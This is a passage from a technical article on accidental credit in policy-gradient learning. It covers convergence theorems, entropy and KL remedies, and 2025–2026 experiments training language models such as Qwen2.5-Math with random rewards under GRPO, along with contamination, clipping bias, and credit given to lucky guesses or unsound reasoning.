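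A guarantee of eventual convergence may be of little use for a run of fixed length. *Small steps no more* tests its theorem on four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, using ten runs of a million steps at each step size. The 2023 theorem would have required a step size of at most about 0.00007. At step sizes of 1 and 10, all the runs converged quickly. At 100, one run in ten was still stuck near a worse action at the end, and at 1,000, three in ten were. Another run at 100 recovered after a long stretch with almost no progress. Among the runs that escaped, those with larger step sizes converged faster in the final stage.

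Very small steps are also impractical. Lattimore's main theorem in continuous time requires a step size below about 0.0000004 for a million trials and a difference in average reward of 0.01 between the best action and the next. At that step size, a learner that starts at even odds between two actions would choose the better one just under 50.1 percent of the time after those million trials.

The starting policy can also delay learning for a long time. Mei and colleagues constructed a case in which the learner makes almost no progress for a period inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability. In their 2023 simulations with ten actions, the best action started at 2 or 3 percent, and the learner found it only after a long plateau. Subtracting the average reward, which usually helps, made the delay worse. The learner was mostly picking one inferior action, so the average settled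 near that action's reward, and the best action gained little the few times the learner tried it. Lattimore reports that Baudry and colleagues found a small problem in the proof's argument about lost reward, and the corrected limit is probably slightly weaker.

The extreme case is lock-in. Suppose accidental credit has strengthened a habit until the policy omits it only once in a million rollouts. A training run of another 100,000 rollouts then has about a 90 percent chance of never sampling the alternative. Without such a sample, the learner cannot compare the two and find out how much reward the habit loses. The theorem still holds, since the learner would eventually try the alternative, but the training run will probably end first.

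### What the usual remedies do

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. Chung and colleagues note that it can prevent lock-in but also stops the policy from fully reaching the best one. For a single habit we can see how large that price is. A bonus of strength β changes the average update to

α × p × (1 − p) × (−c − β × θ)

which is zero at θ = −c/β. A neutral habit is then pulled towards 50 percent instead of drifting to an extreme. A habit that costs 0.1 ends up almost extinct at β = 0.01, because θ settles at −10. But a habit that costs 0.01 settles at θ = −1, which means that the policy keeps it 27 percent of the time. The bonus prevents small differences in reward from deciding the outcome, whether they come from luck or from a real cost. It also acts slowly near certainty, since it contains the same factor p(1 − p) as everything else.

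A KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the formula, the distance from the reference value θ₀ replaces θ, so the average update is zero at θ₀ − c/β. With β = 0.01, a neutral phrase that the original model used 5 percent of the time would stay near 5 percent. A phrase that it used 90 percent of the time and that lowers reward by 0.01 would fall only to about 77 percent. A KL penalty therefore limits new accidental habits but preserves old ones, including those that lower reward. The clipping used in language-model training also limits how far the policy can move on one batch.

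Larger batches reduce the noise. Averaging over 100 rollouts at a step size of 0.1 has roughly the same effect as taking single rollouts at a step size of 0.001, so a habit that lowers reward is far less likely to become more common by chance. But reducing the frequency of a habit that lowers reward by 0.1 from 99 to 50 percent still takes about 10,800 updates, which now require over a million rollouts. If a habit doesn't affect reward, a larger batch only slows its drift.

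Chung and colleagues instead favour choosing actions with a separate sampling policy that gives every action some minimum probability, and reweighting the results so that the average update stays correct. They proved that even the natural gradient then converges to the best action, with any bounded baseline. The minimum probability may shrink over time, but only more slowly than 1/√t. This addresses lock-in directly, because the learner keeps collecting evidence about actions that its learned policy no longer favours. Trying those actions loses some reward, and for language models it is hard to define the set of actions.

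### Shared weights and tasks with many steps

The proofs so far assume that each action has its own logit, but actions in a neural network share weights, which can prevent a learner from dropping a habit. Suppose a single weight w controls answer length, and the logits of a short, a medium and a long answer are −w, 0 and w. Raising w favours the long answer and lowering it favours the short one, so the medium answer never has a probability above one third. If only the medium answer is right, training cannot make the policy reliable.

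*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) proves that the softmax gradient does not always reach the best policy when logits are weighted sums of shared features, even if those features can represent the rewards exactly. But an imperfect representation does not always prevent success. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows that if the features meet certain conditions, a learner with shared features converges for any fixed step size, as in *Small steps no more*. Both results concern weighted sums, which are far simpler than a deep network.

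These results also concern only a single decision. In a task with many steps, softmax policy gradient does converge if the learner knows the exact gradient, but Mei and colleagues noted in 2021 that the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of situations. Real learners have to estimate the gradient from samples. *Small steps no more* lists the extension to tasks with many steps as an open problem.

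Chung and colleagues tested a task with many steps, a 10 by 10 grid divided into four rooms. Two nearby rooms contained goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest contained one worth 1. They gave the learner exact action values, so its estimates of return had no noise, and averaged the results over 50 runs. When the baseline was set 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the natural gradient learner's policy quickly became nearly deterministic and got stuck, reaching no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the learner explored for longer and earned more reward, but it still had not fully converged to the best policy when training ended.

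## Language models trained on random rewards, 2025 and 2026

Training a language model on random rewards is the closest modern counterpart to Skinner's experiment, in which pigeons received food on a timer. The model writes answers to maths problems, and a random number generator decides which answers earn a reward, so nothing the model does affects the outcome. The convergence proofs do not cover this setting, because a language model makes thousands of choices in a row with shared weights. If accidental credit can build habits in a large network, they should appear in these experiments, because all the credit is accidental.

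In 2025, researchers who tried this found that one model became much better at maths. Several groups have since argued about why.

### GRPO and the coin toss

The experiments modify reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

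For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often 16. GRPO gives each response the advantage

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 8 of 16 responses earn a reward, those 8 get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If only 4 earn a reward, those 4 get +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Every token in a response gets the advantage of the whole response.

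GRPO usually takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that wrote the responses, so GRPO multiplies each token's advantage A by a ratio, the token's new probability divided by its old one. To stop the policy from moving too far on one batch, it also clips this ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. For each token, it maximises

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

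This expression stops growing, and the token gets no further push, once a token from a winning response has become 20 percent more likely or a token from a losing response has become 20 percent less likely.

If a coin toss sets the reward, every response in a group has the same chance of any given advantage, regardless of its content. The average update before clipping is therefore zero, as it was for the stock phrase, so only drift should remain.

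### A maths model that improved on coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model with seven billion parameters, for 300 steps. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4 percent before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
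| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Of these rewards, only the coin toss is independent of the model's response. The reward for wrong answers is a systematic reward error, although Shao and colleagues suspect that it still favoured largely sound reasoning because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones.

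Random rewards given with probability 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001 all eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, after a period of fluctuation. At a probability of 0.001, only about one in 63 groups of 16 contains a reward, so the model learned nothing from almost all groups. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected.

Most random rewards may land on correct answers, but Shao and colleagues point out that this cannot explain why the rewards help. GRPO penalises the responses that get no reward, and if most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalised ones.

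Most other models did not benefit from coin-toss rewards. Llama and OLMo models (open models from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI) improved little or got worse when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the coin toss. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with coin tosses, but only after 100 steps and by just 4.9 points on AMC, another set of competition problems.

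The Qwen2.5-Math models stood out for what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, which means writing Python code and predicting its output without running it. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 percent of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the rest. During training with coin-toss rewards, the share of answers with code gradually rose to as much as 95.6 percent.

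We estimate that the shift towards code accounts for nearly half of the 21.4-point gain. If the share of answers using code rises from 65 to 95.6 percent and the accuracy of each style stays the same, the overall score rises from 49.4 to about 59.5 percent. This estimate is rough because the model may have used code mostly on problems that suited it. Shao and colleagues tested the effect directly by making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence lowered accuracy by 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 21.6 points for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, because those models are bad at reasoning in code.

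Much of the improvement therefore came from using an existing skill more often. This does not explain why rewards set by coin toss would favour that skill over the alternatives.

### Remembered test questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the test problems. They gave it the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and had it continue the text. It reproduced the missing part exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6 percent. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen's figures dropped to 0 and 2 percent. This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that test problems were in the model's original training data.

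Shao and colleagues' results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination fit this explanation. On the 2024 problems, coin-toss rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than any of the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these. Random rewards made training unstable, with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. They concluded that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. Ruling out mathematical strength goes too far, because evaluating a long expression with fractions and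 powers is a different skill from solving competition problems, and a model could be strong at one without having much untapped ability in the other.

Wu and colleagues also found that part of the gain came from a low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, which has not been trained on conversations, and putting its prompts into the official chat template (the standard markers for a conversation) lowers its accuracy substantially. Reinforcement learning then largely restored the accuracy it had without the template.

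*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes the contamination explanation, so the result cannot confirm it.

Contamination explains why Qwen2.5-Math had so much to gain on MATH-500, but not why training on random rewards would bring out the memorised answers.

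### Whether clipping favours old habits

Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping was responsible. For example, a model might solve problems by method A in 90 percent of its answers and by method B in 10 percent, with a single parameter controlling the choice, as for the stock phrase. A response that uses B changes B's probability by a proportion 81 times larger than a response that uses A changes A's, so B hits the clipping limits far more often. At those limits, a win multiplies B's probability by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so one of each takes B from 10 to 9.6 percent. Method A cannot hit the upper limit, because increasing 90 percent by a fifth would exceed 100 percent. Under random rewards, clipping therefore tends to make the common method more common.

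Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that in a bandit with two equally good actions, GRPO favoured whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE favoured neither. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO (a form of REINFORCE that uses the average of the other responses as the baseline) and REBEL (an approximation of the natural gradient), which follow the true gradient. That gradient is zero on average for a random reward. PPO and GRPO, which clip the policy ratio, changed accuracy considerably, but GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. A consistent bias towards a useful habit should have raised it both times.

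Shao and colleagues had removed clipping from their own training in three ways, two of which took only one gradient step per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1. None of these runs matched the gain from clipped training within 650 steps. But when they repeated the unclipped runs with other random seeds, some improved strongly and others got worse. In February 2026, they revised the paper's summary to give clipping bias as the explanation, and added that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

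By then, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, had obtained nearly the opposite result. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without clipping, using Shao and colleagues' settings of fair-coin rewards, groups of 16 and no KL penalty. The unclipped runs often improved, and some of the clipped ones declined. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. They calculated that the main part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes to it, and concluded that clipping provides no useful learning signal.

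The calculation alone does not rule out clipping as the cause of the gains. The clipping correction might always push the same way, and a steady push catches up with noise 17 times its size after about 17², or roughly 300, responses, far fewer than a training run uses. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence, because they show that a model can improve on coin-toss rewards without clipping. The two groups' contrary results may come from differences in prompts or from luck. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to its prompt that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its initial score.

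In Chen and colleagues' runs, entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy sometimes improved in both cases. Their theory explains how random pushes alone can change entropy. If a policy has two equally likely options, a small random push to its logit makes it more certain, whichever direction the push takes. If one option already has a probability of 95 percent, a push towards it adds less certainty than an equal push away removes, so the policy becomes less certain on average. Random pushes lower entropy on average when each option's probability is between about 18 and 82 percent, and raise it outside that range.

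Clipping also prevents very large updates. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, was then trained with coin-toss rewards and no clipping. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy collapsed.

### What the starting model allows

That distilled Llama model also improved with clipping, by about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. Chen and colleagues also found early gains in QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from the Qwen family, when they trained it on harder problems. The effect is therefore not specific to Qwen2.5-Math. These results don't fully rule out contamination, however, because Chen and colleagues report signs that both the Llama model's base model and its teacher had seen MATH-500.

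Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by the model's strength. In a group of responses, a coin toss rewards some wrong answers and penalises some correct ones, and they measure how much credit the correct answers lose compared with accurate rewards. With G responses of which n are correct, the average loss is

n × (G − n) / G

For 16 responses, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. A strong model therefore loses less, and its training is more stable.

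But a strong model also has less credit to lose, since accurate rewards would give the correct answers in those two groups exactly 4 and 1.75 in total. Random rewards give correct answers no net credit on average, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why strong models fluctuate less but not why they improve.

A learner can only reinforce what it samples, so the starting model limits what training can strengthen. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured this by training models with correct rewards to produce a particular film quote. Qwen2-7B produced the quote in 3.5 percent of its responses before training and in 99.9 percent afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5 to 10 percent. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples before training, and it did not learn to. Random rewards have the same limit,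 and they also can't single out the response that deserves credit.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that the starting model matters even when the sampled responses are identical. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one saved at the end of general pre-training and the other after five billion more tokens of mid-training, a stage that adds selected high-quality and task-focused data. They tested both on simple arithmetic word problems they had generated themselves, so neither version could have memorised the answers.

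Each version wrote a fixed set of responses, and both versions then trained on both sets for 500 updates. On a given set, the two versions received the same random reward for each response, and the small group of extra weights that training adjusted started at the same values in both. Mao and colleagues ran this experiment 16 times.

| Who wrote the responses | Learner | Accuracy before | Average change, in points | Best final accuracy |
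|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The learners were given identical responses with identical random rewards. Chen and colleagues' account concerns only the quality of the responses and which ones were lucky, so it cannot explain the difference between the learners. Tang and Berseth's analysis showed that, in a network with shared weights, an update's effect on other situations depends on how the network connects them. The later version evidently had arithmetic skills that random rewards could bring into use, which the earlier version mostly lacked.

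The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues trained a somewhat later version of OLMo-2-7B on questions made of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. With random tokens alone, no run exceeded 23 percent. Neither kind of prompt contained a problem with a correct answer, so the improvement cannot have come from rewarding correct answers. Most likely, the instruction made the model write maths-like reasoning and a final answer in the right format, and some of the random updates made it respond this way more reliably.

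### How much depends on luck

Mao and colleagues' averages hide large differences between runs. When the later version trained on the earlier version's responses, the 16 runs gained 72 points in total, but 66.5 of those came from one run, which went from 13.5 to 80 percent. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average.

In a further test, the later version wrote fresh responses as it trained, as in ordinary GRPO. Random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 percentage points over eight runs. Four of the runs ended between 59 and 77.5 percent, so the other four must have averaged between about 8 and 17 percent, close to the 13.5 percent where they started. Mao and colleagues repeated the test at twelve stages of mid-training. The average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 percentage points and exceeded 10 at only three of those stages.

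The average of +26.8 has a standard error of roughly 10 points because the eight runs vary widely. It is also the highest of twelve averages, so it is probably an overestimate, like the highest of several noisy estimates in Q-learning. If the other eleven averages were equally uncertain, chance alone would be expected to produce a gap of about 34 points between the highest and lowest. The observed gap is 39. The differences between neighbouring versions of the model may therefore be mostly chance.

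These results match what drift would produce. Mao and colleagues prove that the rewards in these runs carried no information about which answers were correct, yet some runs ended up far better than others that started from the same weights. The differences came only from which responses the model happened to sample and which of those happened to be rewarded.

One objection is that drift should average out, so the average change should be zero. That holds for the parameters but not for accuracy. Suppose that a model has a useful routine that solves 80 percent of problems, that it solves none without it, and that it uses the routine in 15 percent of its answers. Its accuracy is then 12 percent. Let a single parameter θ control the routine, starting at −1.73 and drifting with no preferred direction until the model uses the routine in either 1 or 99 percent of its answers, which correspond to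 θ = −4.6 and θ = +4.6. Because the drift is a fair game, the chance of reaching the top first is

(4.6 − 1.73) / 9.2 ≈ 0.31

About 31 percent of runs end near 79 percent accuracy and the rest end near 1 percent. Average accuracy is about 25 percent, a gain of 13 points, even though most runs get worse and the reward never favours the routine. A model that started by using the routine in 85 percent of its answers would lose 13 points on average. Drift alone can raise the average accuracy of a model with hidden ability because a low score has more room to rise than to fall.

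The example has one parameter and is trained until the habit is nearly fixed, while real runs have far more parameters and only a few hundred steps. But it gives a reason why Mao and colleagues' model, which started at 13.5 percent, often gained, while the OLMo 3 model that Clay and colleagues trained on random rewards got worse. The OLMo 3 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 86 percent to about 32 percent after 400 steps on 100 maths prompts.

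Clay and colleagues explain such results by the range of prompts. They argue that repeating the same 100 prompts strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which can help or harm, while random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts make the model less certain about everything. Their measurements support part of this. On the narrow set, OLMo 3 became slightly more certain, and its scores on general knowledge and instruction-following fell by only two or three points. On the broad set, its uncertainty jumped around step 400 and its scores on all three tests collapsed at the same time. Versions with more fine-tuning collapsed later. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on the narrow set. On the broad set, it gained little on MATH-500-type problems and did worse on AMC.

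Sharpening does not explain the fall in accuracy from 86 to 32 percent, though. Most of the model's most likely answers were right, so simply strengthening them should have kept accuracy high. The two prompt sets also differ in size and subject, so the experiment can't show which difference matters. The rise in uncertainty on the broad set is expected, because language models are already nearly certain of most of the tokens they write, and random pushes to a nearly certain choice make it less certain on average, as in Chen and colleagues' example with two options.

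Drift does not obviously explain Shao and colleagues' original result. Code reasoning started at 65 percent, and by the same calculation, drift would raise it to 99 percent in 57 percent of runs and lower it to 1 percent in the others. Yet accuracy rose for all four reward probabilities. If accuracy depended on code reasoning alone, that would happen by chance only about one time in ten. Wu and colleagues also saw accuracy rise when they repeated the experiment. Something probably pushed those runs in the same direction. Clipping and recovery from the chat template are both candidates, but neither group's experiments separate their effects.

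### Explanations that survive

Clipping introduces bias even in a bandit problem that does not involve language. It may have helped in Shao and colleagues' runs, but it can't be necessary, because unclipped runs also improved. Qwen's contamination on MATH-500 is well established, so its gains there are weak evidence of better reasoning. Contamination can't explain every gain, though, because OLMo-2 improved on newly generated problems. Gains do seem to require a starting model with some ability that it does not yet use reliably, whether that is memorised answers, competent code reasoning or familiarity with a type of word problem. Whether a run brings out that ability depends heavily on luck.

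A new reward that adds 20 points to a Qwen2.5-Math model may be no better than a random one. In the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend testing rewards on several families of models and running random rewards as a control. One control run would not be enough, because results differ between seeds.

The accuracy gains are not in themselves evidence of a superstitious habit. The model already used code reasoning in two thirds of its answers before training on random rewards, much as Skinner's pigeons already stepped and bobbed before he fed them on a timer. Code reasoning also raised accuracy, so the extra code was useful even though the reward that strengthened it was random. When Shao and colleagues trained the same model on correct rewards, the share of answers with code rose sharply at first, then declined as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary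 language.

As with the pigeons, a mannerism that differs between learners with the same starting point would be better evidence of accidental credit. Measuring accuracy would not reveal a mannerism that has no effect on it, so an experimenter would have to compare the text of the responses across many seeds, then switch to correct rewards to see whether the mannerism lasts.

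## Lucky answers and credit spread over whole responses, 2025 and 2026

In ordinary training, a program checks the final answer, so the reward is usually correct rather than random. But GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the coin-toss experiments, gives every token in a response the same reward. As a result, a response that reaches the right answer by luck gets as much credit as one that reasons its way there.

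### How much a lucky answer counts

When each answer is simply right or wrong, GRPO's advantage depends only on the number of right answers in the group, n+, and the number of wrong ones, n−. It is

√(n−/n+) for a right answer and −√(n+/n−) for a wrong one

In a group of 16 answers with only one right, that answer gets a weight of √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for a right answer in an evenly split group. The extra weight makes sense if the model solved a problem it usually fails, since a rare success is worth learning from. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a lucky guess gets the same extra weight.

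They split the probability of a right answer into two parts:

p_r + (1 − p_r) × p_g

Here p_r is the probability that the model reasons its way to the answer, and p_g is the probability that it reaches the answer some other way. On a question with four options, p_g is 1/4, so a model that never reasons averages four right answers in a group of 16. About one group in 19 would contain exactly one right answer, and GRPO would give that guess a weight of 3.87. Wang and colleagues call the part of the credit that goes to guesses the spurious advantage. The guessed letter earned the reward, but everything the model wrote before it gets the same credit.

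Suppose the model reasons successfully 10 percent of the time and otherwise guesses. It is right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5 percent of the time, and only 31 percent of its right answers come from reasoning.

### Why guessing still loses on average

Most guesses are wrong, and GRPO penalises those. In the same example, with a large group, a right answer counts about +1.44 and a wrong one about −0.69. A reasoned response is always right, so it always gets +1.44. A guess is right a quarter of the time, so on average it gets

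0.25 × 1.44 − 0.75 × 0.69 ≈ −0.16

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, β the probability that unsound reasoning does, p_c the share of responses with sound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the reward. In a large group, the average advantage is

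(1 − p_c) × (α − β) / σ for sound reasoning

−p_c × (α − β) / σ for unsound reasoning

If α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more common on average, even though the reward depends only on the answer. The theorem also applies only to groups with both right and wrong answers.

The two papers are compatible. In Wang and colleagues' split, α is 1 and β is p_g, so Wen and colleagues' condition holds whenever guesses sometimes fail. How strongly GRPO discourages guessing depends on how often the model reasons. The figures below are for a question with four options and large groups.

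| How often the model reasons | Share of right answers that are guesses | Credit for a right answer | Credit for a wrong answer | Average credit for a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 96 percent | +1.70 | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| 10 percent | 69 percent | +1.44 | −0.69 | −0.16 |
| 50 percent | 20 percent | +0.77 | −1.29 | −0.77 |

In the first row, nearly all the right answers are guesses, and the average push against guessing is tiny. About 85 percent of groups of 16 would contain no reasoned response, so GRPO would only be comparing lucky guesses with unlucky ones. Those updates are noise, and they can cause drift in any mannerism that happened to accompany the lucky guesses. In the last row, guesses are a small share of the successes and lose a lot of credit. The spurious advantage therefore adds noise rather than teaching a model to guess, and the noise is worst early in training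 on questions that the model cannot yet solve but can easily guess.

### How guessable the training problems are

Wang and colleagues argue that lucky answers are a problem in training sets with free-form answers as well as in multiple-choice ones. In MATH-7.5K, a widely used training set of about 7,500 maths problems, they classed 55.95 percent of the problems as bounded, meaning that the answer has a short form with few possible values. The share falls from 69.2 percent on the easiest problems to 45.9 percent on the hardest.

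However, the threshold for "bounded" is low, since it covers any type of answer that a random guess of the right form would get correct at least 0.5 percent of the time. Nearly a quarter of the problems have an integer between −10 and 10 as the answer, which a random guess gets correct 4.8 percent of the time. Another 23 percent have an integer between −100 and 100, which a random guess gets correct 0.5 percent of the time. Averaged over the whole set, a random guess of the right form would be correct about 1.5 percent of the time, far below the 25 percent for a question with four options.

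A model can do slightly better by favouring common answers. Always answering "2" scores 2.69 percent. Wang and colleagues also report that picking at random from the ten most common answers scores 20.6 percent, but this cannot be right, since none of the ten scores more than 2.69 percent alone. The figure must be the share of problems whose answer is among the ten, so a random pick would score about 2 percent. On problems like these, lucky guesses matter mainly when the model almost never finds the solution.

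### A different weight for rare successes

Wang and colleagues' remedy, SignBalance, gives every right answer an advantage of +1, however rare it is. Each wrong answer gets −n+/n−, where n+ and n− are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the group, so the total credit and blame still cancel. A single right answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +1 instead of 3.87.

SignBalance's weights are GRPO's multiplied by √(n+/n−), for right and wrong answers alike. Within a group, it therefore treats a guess and a reasoned answer exactly as GRPO does, and it changes only how much the whole group counts. A group with one right answer counts about a quarter as much as under GRPO. A group with 15 right answers counts 3.87 times as much, and its one wrong answer gets a weight of −15. SignBalance reduces the influence of groups in which guesses may account for most of the successes, but it equally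 reduces that of groups in which the model has just solved a hard problem for the first time.

The main test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with half a billion parameters, trained on MATH-7.5K in groups of 16.

| Test, accuracy in percent | Before training | GRPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, free-form answers | 48.40 | 56.60 | 53.60 |
| GSM8K, free-form answers | 47.23 | 49.89 | 49.66 |
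| SAT-Math, multiple choice | 59.38 | 65.62 | 71.88 |
| AQuA, multiple choice | 31.89 | 29.53 | 35.43 |
| Average of eight tests | 33.02 | 34.24 | 36.61 |

GRPO was three points better on MATH-500 and slightly better on GSM8K, where rare successes are more likely to be real. SignBalance did better on the multiple-choice tests. With a three-billion-parameter model, SignBalance also led on MATH-500, by 64.8 to 64.0 percent, but its lead in average score shrank from 2.4 points to 1. A search agent trained with SignBalance averaged 37.8 percent on six sets of factual questions, against 36.4 for the best of six earlier systems.

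These gains are weak evidence that lucky guesses were the cause. All the SAT-Math scores are multiples of 1/64, so the test probably has 64 questions, and the gain of 6.3 points would be four more right answers. For each run, Wang and colleagues report the checkpoint (saved version) with the best average on the same eight tests. They also tried a simpler rule that gives +1 to every right answer and −1 to every wrong one. It matched SignBalance on SAT-Math but scored only 51.8 percent on MATH-500.

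A larger doubt is that only 46 of the 7,399 training problems that Wang and colleagues could classify have answers from a short list of options, so lucky guesses at lettered options can have had little effect on what the model learned. They show two examples in which the GRPO-trained model worked out the right answer and then chose the wrong letter. In one, it found that the largest proper factor of 54,321 is 18,107, then chose the option that said 121. They interpret this as a shortcut learned from lucky letters, but a very small model may just be bad at matching its result to an option. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether the model's reasoning improved.

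### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through unsound reasoning as well as by guessing. Wen and colleagues give the example of a problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger base model from the same family, assumed that the rhombus was a square and then put its centre in the wrong place, but still got the right answer, 480.

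Such cases bear on a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that a base model catches up with its trained version if both get enough attempts at each problem and one right answer counts as success. They concluded that training only makes the model more likely to use reasoning it already has. Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison but counted a correct answer only if a second language model judged the reasoning sound. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Much of the base model's apparent ability on these problems was luck. The trained model's advantage was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC, and absent on Minerva, a test with many physics questions that the training data did not cover.

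To see when the improvement appears, Wen and colleagues repeated that model's training, which uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on about 17,000 maths problems. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps, as the theorem predicts. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly nearly every time, yet for the median question only about 70 percent of the right answers had sound reasoning.

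The remaining flaws are hard to remove because once every answer in a group is right, every advantage is zero, and training can no longer separate good reasoning from bad. The theorem does not rule this out, since it treats all unsound reasoning as one class. For example, a model's responses to a problem might be 20 percent sound and right, 20 percent flawed but always right, and 60 percent flawed and wrong. Flawed reasoning as a whole is right only a quarter of the time, so on average it loses credit. But the flawed method that always works gets the same credit as the sound one. If the model learns the three kinds of response separately, the first two grow together until each makes up half of the responses. Sound reasoning rises from 20 to 50 percent, consistent with the theorem, but half of the right answers still come from flawed reasoning.

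Shared weights probably help, since treating a rhombus as a square gives the wrong answer on most other problems. This may be why the share of sound reasoning kept rising in Wen and colleagues' run. Shared weights would not correct a flawed method that works on most of the training set.

The condition that sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning can also fail. A base model might hold a false belief that happens to produce right answers, but make arithmetic errors when it tries the proper method. Outcome rewards would then favour the false belief in every run, so this would be a systematic reward error rather than accidental credit. Wen and colleagues suspect that reinforced flaws of this kind explain why DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a base model trained directly with reinforcement learning, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages, but they did not test this.

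Wen and colleagues tested whether the reasoning had become more useful by fine-tuning the base model to imitate responses collected at different stages of training. Responses from later stages led to better results on AIME, even when the judge had found errors in them, so an error in a response does not make the rest worthless. The judge is a weak point because it is a model with eight billion parameters and sometimes contradicted itself on the same response, so they asked it three times and checked some cases by hand. Their theorem also covers only the training questions. They observed improvement on new questions but did not prove it.

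### Credit for agents that act over many turns

An agent that searches the web or operates a shop page acts and reads the result over many turns, so a single reward at the end covers many separate decisions. Some methods give credit in smaller units, either by training a separate judge, called a process reward model, to score each step, or by estimating each turn's contribution from the outcomes of attempts in similar situations.

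PPO already gives different tokens different credit. Its critic predicts the final reward after every token, and when the prediction rises, the latest token and those shortly before it gain credit. This credit may not go to good behaviour. In *C3*, Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied a search agent with two undesirable behaviours that simple rules can detect: invalid actions, such as a search request without its closing marker, and query loops, in which the agent repeats a search.

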